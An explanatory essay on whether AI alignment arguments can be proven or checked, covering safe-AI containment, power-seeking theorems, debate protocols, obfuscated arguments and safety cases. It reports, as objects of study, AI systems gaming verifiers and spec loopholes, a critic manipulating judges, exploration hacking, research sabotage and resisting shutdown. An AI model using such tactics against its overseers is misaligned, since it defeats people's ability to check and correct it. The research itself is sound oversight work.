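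Dalrymple said in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the programme had mostly funded theory and that he expected useful tools by the end of 2027. He compared unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use inside a containment vessel. The AI would work in a sealed environment and produce software, or small networks that each do one job, along with proofs about them. Only the proven products would leave the environment. Dalrymple still thinks this is technically feasible, but he no longer expects competing countries and companies to restrict themselves to it.

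The applied work is at an early stage. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing the models into tools with industrial partners.

Formal verification has a better record with conventional software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by hired testers, even on a manned helicopter. In *Containment Verification* (2026), Moon and Varshney give a machine-checked proof that the software through which an AI agent acts enforces certain limits whatever the model outputs. None of these results shows that a general-purpose model is safe.

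### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that people can prove things about symbols but only estimate what happens in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain bugs would not make the code fail, but not that the landing would succeed or that the computer's circuits would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Removing every software failure would therefore still leave about 40 per cent of missions failing.

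Dickson's other main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that a new sequence is harmless, one would have to predict what it does in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The amount of data would also be a problem, since mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, noting that scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

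A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that the actual proposal is narrower, and quotes Dalrymple and colleagues on DNA machines "that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". Comparing an order with a list of known pathogens doesn't require simulating anyone, so Dickson's objection isn't convincing there. But the same paper also proposes an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that its risk of harmful uses is below a set limit, and the objection is convincing against that proposal.

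In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple favours narrow specifications for this reason. For example, one could prove that a robotic factory makes only protective masks, instead of proving that a genetic sequence is not a dangerous virus. On this view, a world model only has to support proofs that certain bad outcomes are unlikely, not predict everything, and the scientific laws behind it are fairly simple compared with the machines people build. But Dalrymple says checking such a model for large-scale problems could take many thousands of scientists.

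*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives two more replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can plan reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is plausible, but the AI's model might exist only inside a network that nobody can read, while the framework needs one that people can audit. The second is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make the resulting guarantee any stronger.

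Dickson also doubts that people could tell whether a proof applies to the machine they are using. A buyer would have to inspect the circuits for defects and hidden changes, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. Ammann lists the same difficulty among the programme's open problems.

The effort of writing proofs used to be another serious objection, but AI has largely removed it for claims that someone can state exactly. Work that used to take people years, as with the Kepler proof, now takes AI agents days. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proving, but expected much less help with modelling and specification, and so far the large savings in effort have been in proving. Nothing checks a specification the way the kernel checks any proof that an AI system writes. Ammann expects that as proofs get easier to write, trust will increasingly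 rest on specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people examine them.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

One part of the case for AI risk, the instrumental convergence thesis, already has a mathematical version. The thesis is that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for almost any final goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved theorems about this for simple mathematical environments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites their work as a formal statement of the thesis.

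In these environments, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a fixed reward in each. Suppose it can either shut down, which leaves it in state A forever, or keep running and then settle permanently in B or C. It chooses the option with the highest average reward in the long run.

1. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states.
2. A has the highest reward in two of them, so shutting down is best in those two. Staying on is best in the other four.
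3. The pattern holds for any other rewards. Whenever shutting down is strictly best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes staying on strictly best. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and shutdown can never win the count.

If there were 999 places to settle instead of two, and all the rewards were different, shutting down would be best in only one in a thousand reward assignments. The general theorems extend this argument to larger environments in which one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus more.

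"Most" in these theorems means most ways of rearranging the rewards. It is not the probability that a real system will behave in a certain way, because developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to find. They also note that the theorems apply only to finite environments and to agents that act optimally, which real trained systems rarely do. Even so, they write that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

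Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than these theorems support. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but that does not mean they would rob a bank if they could get away with it, since they also care about other people and the law. Similarly, power may be useful to an AI system that is unwilling to disempower humanity to get it. An agent that keeps B and C available has more options than one that shuts down, but it has taken nothing from anyone. Thorstad's objection shows that the theorems leave most of the argument for danger still to be made, not that AI systems will be safe.

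*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the theorems. It criticizes their specific assumptions about goals and situations but defends the underlying idea using different definitions of power. It concludes that such results are more likely to predict what AI systems do if those systems could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement that agents act optimally. Its results cover many ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes.

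Turner has since expressed strong reservations about the original paper. He thinks it treats reward as a trained system's goal. In training, reward is a signal for adjusting the network, and the finished system may pursue a different goal. He now considers optimal behaviour a misleading starting point for thinking about alignment, and he worried that publicizing even the later results would make people's thinking worse. He still finds the theorems beautiful. A later version of the original paper warns that its results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

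This dispute is about whether real AI systems resemble the agents in the theorems. Neither Thorstad nor Turner objects to the deductions, so checking every step in Lean would do almost nothing to settle the dispute.

### Older warnings about proof

*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2013) makes the general point with an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin published a code in which the sender squares a message and keeps the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that decoding messages is as hard as factoring n, which nobody can do in practice when n is large enough.

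Rabin's proof shows that anyone who can decode messages can also factor n. This helps an attacker who can get the owner's computer to decode a number. Take n = 77. The attacker picks 10 and sends 23, the remainder when 10² is divided by 77. Four numbers have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the computer returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and has broken the code. The theorem is correct, but it applies to an attacker who never receives a decoded reply.

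The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, respect the freedom and well-being of everyone else who does. András Kornai's *Bounding the Impact of AGI* (2014) suggests that this principle could restrain highly rational AI systems if someone could formally show that Gewirth's argument is conclusive. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller checked a version of the argument in Isabelle in 2018. Philosophers can still reject its premises, and a very capable AI system might not be consistent in the way the argument requires.

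### Systems trained to satisfy a checker

AI companies can use proof assistants in training by rewarding a model whenever the checker accepts its proof. In ARIA's 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that a trusted kernel is much harder for an AI system to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But a model could also earn the reward by exploiting a bug in the checker or a loophole in the specification. In the water tank example, it could exploit the loophole with a controller that never runs the pump.

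Some specialists in formal verification worry that a model trained this way could also become good at deceiving people if it has to get its tricks past human or AI reviewers as well as the kernel. In 2026 two of them bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof would pass comparator and then withstand at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean users. The one who expects this points out that training by reward has repeatedly produced models that cheat. The other also expects models to try to cheat, but thinks Lean users have so many ways to examine a suspicious proof that they would find the trick sooner. Breitner observed that no AI agent had yet tried to exploit Lean without being asked. That is reassuring about the models he had seen, but not about one that had been rewarded for doing it.

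Dalrymple has proposed closing loopholes in specifications by adding tiebreakers until only one answer qualifies. A specification for a mask, for example, would set requirements for cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape. The AI would then have no freedom to hide anything in its answer. He estimates that people could write such specifications for tasks that account for 5 to 12 per cent of the economy.

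By July 2026 Dalrymple was also urging AI companies to stop training models on rewards from automatic verifiers. He thinks models learn to game the verifiers and become less honest in general. He blames this for the behaviour of OpenAI's model o3, which he calls a pathological liar. His evidence comes largely from his own conversations with successive models, and he admits he cannot pass it on to others.

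## How can a long alignment argument be tested if it cannot be machine-checked?

People can test a long alignment argument by looking for flaws in it, running experiments on the steps that lead to predictions, and recording which steps still lack support. Researchers have been doing this since 2018 with the argument for AI debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The most serious flaw in that argument was in an assumption, and no proof assistant would have detected it.

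### The argument for debate

AI companies train models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, which stops working once people cannot tell which answers are good. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game instead. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. The argument that this favours honesty goes roughly as follows:

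1. Any argument for a false answer contains a false step.
2. The honest debater finds that step and challenges it.
3. The dishonest debater has to defend it with a further argument, which also contains a false step.
4. After enough rounds, the disputed step is so small that the judge can check it alone.
5. Honesty therefore wins, and training makes the systems honest.

For example, a dispute about a large change to a program might shrink to a dispute about which version of a library the program uses.

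A theorem supports this argument. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always carry out the second step. *AI safety via debate* describes debate in ordinary language as only a proposal, since its one experiment used simple images.

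### An error that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems between people, with non-experts as judges. The researchers had fixed several weaknesses in the game. For instance, they added a form of cross-examination because dishonest debaters would use an ambiguous term and later pick whichever meaning suited them. They could not fix the problem they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where.

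Here is a small example. Suppose the question is whether 91 is prime. The honest debater divides 2⁹⁰ by 91 and gets a remainder of 64. By a theorem of Fermat's, the remainder would be 1 if 91 were prime, so 91 is not prime. This calculation does not reveal any factors. The dishonest debater replies:

1. No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
2. No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.
3. Any number below 100 that is not prime has a factor from 2 to 9, so 91 is prime.

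The honest debater knows that one of the first two claims is false but cannot tell which from the remainder. A few divisions settle it for 91, which is 7 × 13, but nobody knows a practical way to find out for the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and a judge who checks one small piece will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

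Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool anyone, because the honest debater could explain that failing to find a factor of a huge number means very little. They also gave a recipe that works for any false claim F. Choose a statement A that neither debater can settle, and assert both "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. Then split each assertion again with two more unsettled statements, B and C:

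| If A is | and | then the only false step is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B implies A |
| false | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| true | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| true | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps and exactly one is false. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct argument of that length. To tell the flawed argument from the correct one, the judge would have to check most of the steps.

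The physics debates suggest this is a practical problem. Honest arguments were also long, reaching about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single small step to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. They compared obfuscated arguments with the wrong proofs that mathematicians have believed for years. Kempe's proof was an easier case, because Heawood could point to the bad step once he found it.

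The 2018 theorem was correct, but its assumption of unlimited computing power hid the main difficulty. Irving and others had raised the possibility of this difficulty years before the human debates showed that a dishonest debater could exploit it with ordinary questions.

### The first repair: write everything down

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. They proved that an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. They also formalized one of the main theorems in Lean.

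The theorem assumes that the honest debater can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, which leaves no hidden part where an error could go unnoticed. But debate was attractive because nobody would have to write out the whole argument. To meet this assumption for a large program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece works before the debate began. Even a polynomial number of steps can be far too many to write down.

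### The second repair: ask for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate protocol that does not require finding the false step. One debater, Alice, breaks her answer into smaller claims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Alice must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and she is rewarded only if she is right.

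Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice cannot gain from this, because a claim she picks blindly is true nine times in ten. In the original game, Bob would have had to name the false claim and would usually have failed.

The theorem has two parts with different assumptions:

- **An honest Alice can win** if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the claims have only a small effect on the answer.
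- **A dishonest Alice gains little on average**, whether or not her argument is stable, as long as Bob can draw on the same abilities as Alice and has somewhat more computing power.

The bound on Bob's computation grows with the number of claims Alice makes at each step. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q claims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The result also assumes that human judgement is correct, and it applies to trained systems only if training leads them to the best strategies.

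Stability is the most restrictive assumption. The table below compares three arguments, each with 99 claims. In the first two, each claim is that a particular study supports a drug, and the majority determines the conclusion.

| Argument | False claims needed to overturn it | Chance of finding one by checking a supporting claim at random |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 | at least 26% |
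| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 | at least 2% |
| A proof that needs all 99 steps | 1 | at least 1% |

Only the first argument is stable in a useful sense. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes objected that the stability assumption rules out any proof in which every step has to be correct. She admired the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed. The 2025 paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use probabilities for messier claims.

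Alice can make an argument stable by giving several independent pieces of evidence for each claim. But the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* emphasizes that a judge may be unable to tell whether the pieces are independent.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities (how likely each claim is given the others) instead of the probability of each claim alone. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error by working closely with the proof, fixed it, and joined the paper as authors. The revised version is dated July 2026. Repairable errors of this kind are common in mathematics.

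### Results from 2026

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler game that covers the same arguments. In the version that Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on single claims. Otherwise he picks a claim at random, with odds that he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice's answer is false, he catches her with probability at least

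1/ρᵈ

where d is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures how sensitive each level is to errors. When 66 of 99 studies agree, ρ is about 4. With five levels like that, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false answer, so a few thousand debates would almost certainly do so. The whole argument would have 99⁵ pieces, or about 9.5 billion. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, while the 2025 theorem covers only the average.

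Li and colleagues also proved that no method that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can do much better than this. When every level needs all 99 of its claims, ρ is 99 and the saving disappears. So for arguments structured like ordinary proofs, a better-designed game of this kind will not remove the need to check a large share of the steps.

Experiments with debate have given mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a model on competition mathematics, using a weaker model as the judge and hiding the correct answers from both. Without an opponent, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong solutions, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent and kept accuracy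 high for much longer. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy to 77.3 per cent.

This worked only because they limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length. In a summary with the same title as the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic pointed out specific mistakes, but also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution.

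Similar tricks also work on people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. Adding jargon, padding, fallacies or a misleading first impression to one side moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The study used only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

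The judge's ability also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate worked better than a single AI adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. These results support using debate to improve training, but they are much weaker evidence that debate would expose a capable system trying to deceive its judge.

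### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The author starts with the claim that the system is safe, splits it into smaller claims, and keeps splitting them until each one rests on a proof, a measurement or other evidence. The author also lists reasons each claim might fail.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, did this for an imagined AI system that carries out AI research inside a company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, which the company regularly resets, and returns something like a research paper. The case rests on four main claims:

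1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game gives correct answers most of the time.
3. It will stay that way in use.
4. The company can tolerate the remaining errors.

The next table gives the main supports for these claims. Only two of the eight are deductions.

| Supporting claim | Support | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power can play the game well | A mathematical proof | Deduction |
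| Training has stopped improving the models | Rewards level off and the outputs look reasonable | Evidence |
| The models are not avoiding better strategies | No reliable method yet | Missing |
| One debate gives nearly the same answer as exploring every possible argument | A mathematical proof | Deduction |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates, some with known answers | Evidence |
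| Small errors do not change the answer | Left blank | Missing |
| The system stays honest in use | Continued training, with checks that it is set up properly | Evidence |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Analysis of what the system can do from the datacentre | Evidence |

The third row concerns exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training never reinforces it. A dishonest model might never try the counterargument that would expose its dishonesty. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting this but call it a major gap.

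Even the deductions can be wrong, because their proofs may contain errors. The sketch relied on the prover–estimator theorem before it was published, and the theorem then needed correcting. A safety case based on the first version would have contained a faulty step, although the correction kept the general approach.

The last row depends on how many errors it takes to do serious harm. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions between resets and gets at most 0.1 per cent of them wrong (both figures are invented). It could then make up to ten bad decisions. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system chooses its errors to do as much damage as possible, so the company would have to show that no ten decisions could cause a disaster. If a single decision could cause one, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would be far too high.

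Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case this way. The sketch is still useful because it identifies the questions that still need answers. A short argument that a system is honest because it passed its tests would look much more complete, but it would leave out most of those questions.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. That helps only if people can tell good alignment research from bad. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if a powerful AI's output could save the world, people would not be able to check it before using it. Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this doesn't fit experience, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development.

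In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth disputes the general principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. People often take this principle from computer science problems such as solving a set of equations, but computer scientists grouped those problems together because their solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops.

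Obfuscated arguments are a case closer to alignment. The procedure for making one is short, but finding the false step may be as hard as factoring a huge number. Li and colleagues also note that finding a flawed claim can take far more computation than making the claims.

A good answer from Christiano's side is to accept only work that comes in a checkable form. A programmer can supply a proof that a particular program stops, even though it may be impossible to tell whether an arbitrary one does. Mathematicians who use Lean must likewise supply a checkable proof, and prover–estimator debate has a similar requirement because it rejects unstable arguments. The remaining disagreement is about whether the most important alignment results can take such a form. Exact theorems and repeatable experiments often can, but nobody has shown how to do this for a claim that tests resemble real use closely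 enough.

Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He expects people to be better at evaluating empirical work, such as an experiment on a training method, than conceptual work, such as an argument about how future systems will behave. He hopes that AI can safely do the empirical work first and so help people learn to evaluate the conceptual work. This seems the most reasonable position, but it leaves the hardest checking until AI systems are more capable.

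Judges may also want the work to succeed. Irving wrote in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary that many organizations plan to supervise automated safety research with methods like debate, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". A judge with that bias would make the same mistake repeatedly, and training would teach the AI system to exploit that mistake.

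### Planted flaws

We can measure how well people check a piece of work by planting errors in it and counting how many they find. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers who responded found two on average, even though the paper was short and in their own field. This suggests that an expert reading may not be enough.

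In a similar test in the detective experiment, Liu and colleagues gave one side in some debates fallacies such as false dilemmas and straw men. The judges moved 7.1 points towards the side with the fallacies, but the margin of error ran from a 3.9-point shift away from that side to an 18-point shift towards it. The study therefore cannot show whether the fallacies helped or hurt.

Neither experiment used alignment research. Barnes wants future debate experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply, and to measure whether they reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether they do slightly better than some alternative. Jacob Pfau, one of the safety case's authors, has suggested a test closer to research judgement. Debaters would see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, and a judge who cannot see the proof would decide. The answer is known,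 but the dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct.

### Which mathematical practices carry over?

Dependency graphs carry over most easily to alignment arguments. A safety case is already a graph of claims, and Buhl and colleagues had to leave two boxes visibly blank when they drew one. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Lean confirmed that the finished lemmas implied the next result, but no program can confirm that a set of trial debates supports the claim that judges make few systematic errors. Readers can see that step in the graph and still have to judge it themselves. Buhl and colleagues also warn that a debater might define a term differently in different branches, so that each branch looks sound but the whole argument fails. Lean would not allow this, because a definition stays the same everywhere it is used.

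The correction to the prover–estimator theorem is evidence that it helps to have other people rework an argument. Three researchers who had not written the original found the error, then reached a stronger result by a different method. Reworking is as useful for the mathematical parts of an alignment argument as for any other mathematics. For the rest, Buhl and colleagues suggest combining separate kinds of argument, such as one about training incentives and one about the inner workings of the model. This is a weaker check than two mathematicians calculating the same quantity, where different answers show that at least one is wrong. Two safety arguments can both conclude that a system is safe because they rely on the same mistaken assumption, and the mistake may not be discovered until the system fails.

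Searching for counterexamples has exposed an error in the theory behind AI training. The paper *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* reports that a widely cited theorem about a common learning method is false as usually stated. Without a condition that keeps certain quantities bounded, learning can keep getting worse instead of settling down. The human debates of 2020 were also a search for counterexamples, since people arguing for false answers looked for ways to win. Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by arithmetic, but a counterexample to the claim that an AI system is honest would be a case in which it deceives someone, and a capable system might do that only where nobody could tell. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence in alignment than in mathematics, because the system may be hiding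 what the searchers are looking for.

Mathematics has relied mostly on unpaid referees, so it offers little evidence about paying critics. The best evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, whose rewarded critic improved the work it criticized but also tried to manipulate the judge. Mathematicians can limit such manipulation by paying only when a critic identifies the exact step that fails or gives a valid counterexample. With many alignment claims, someone has to judge whether an objection is good, and the critic can earn the money by persuading that person. Critics are easiest to pay fairly when an organization plants the flaws itself, but their success then shows only how well they find the kinds of mistake that somebody has already thought of.
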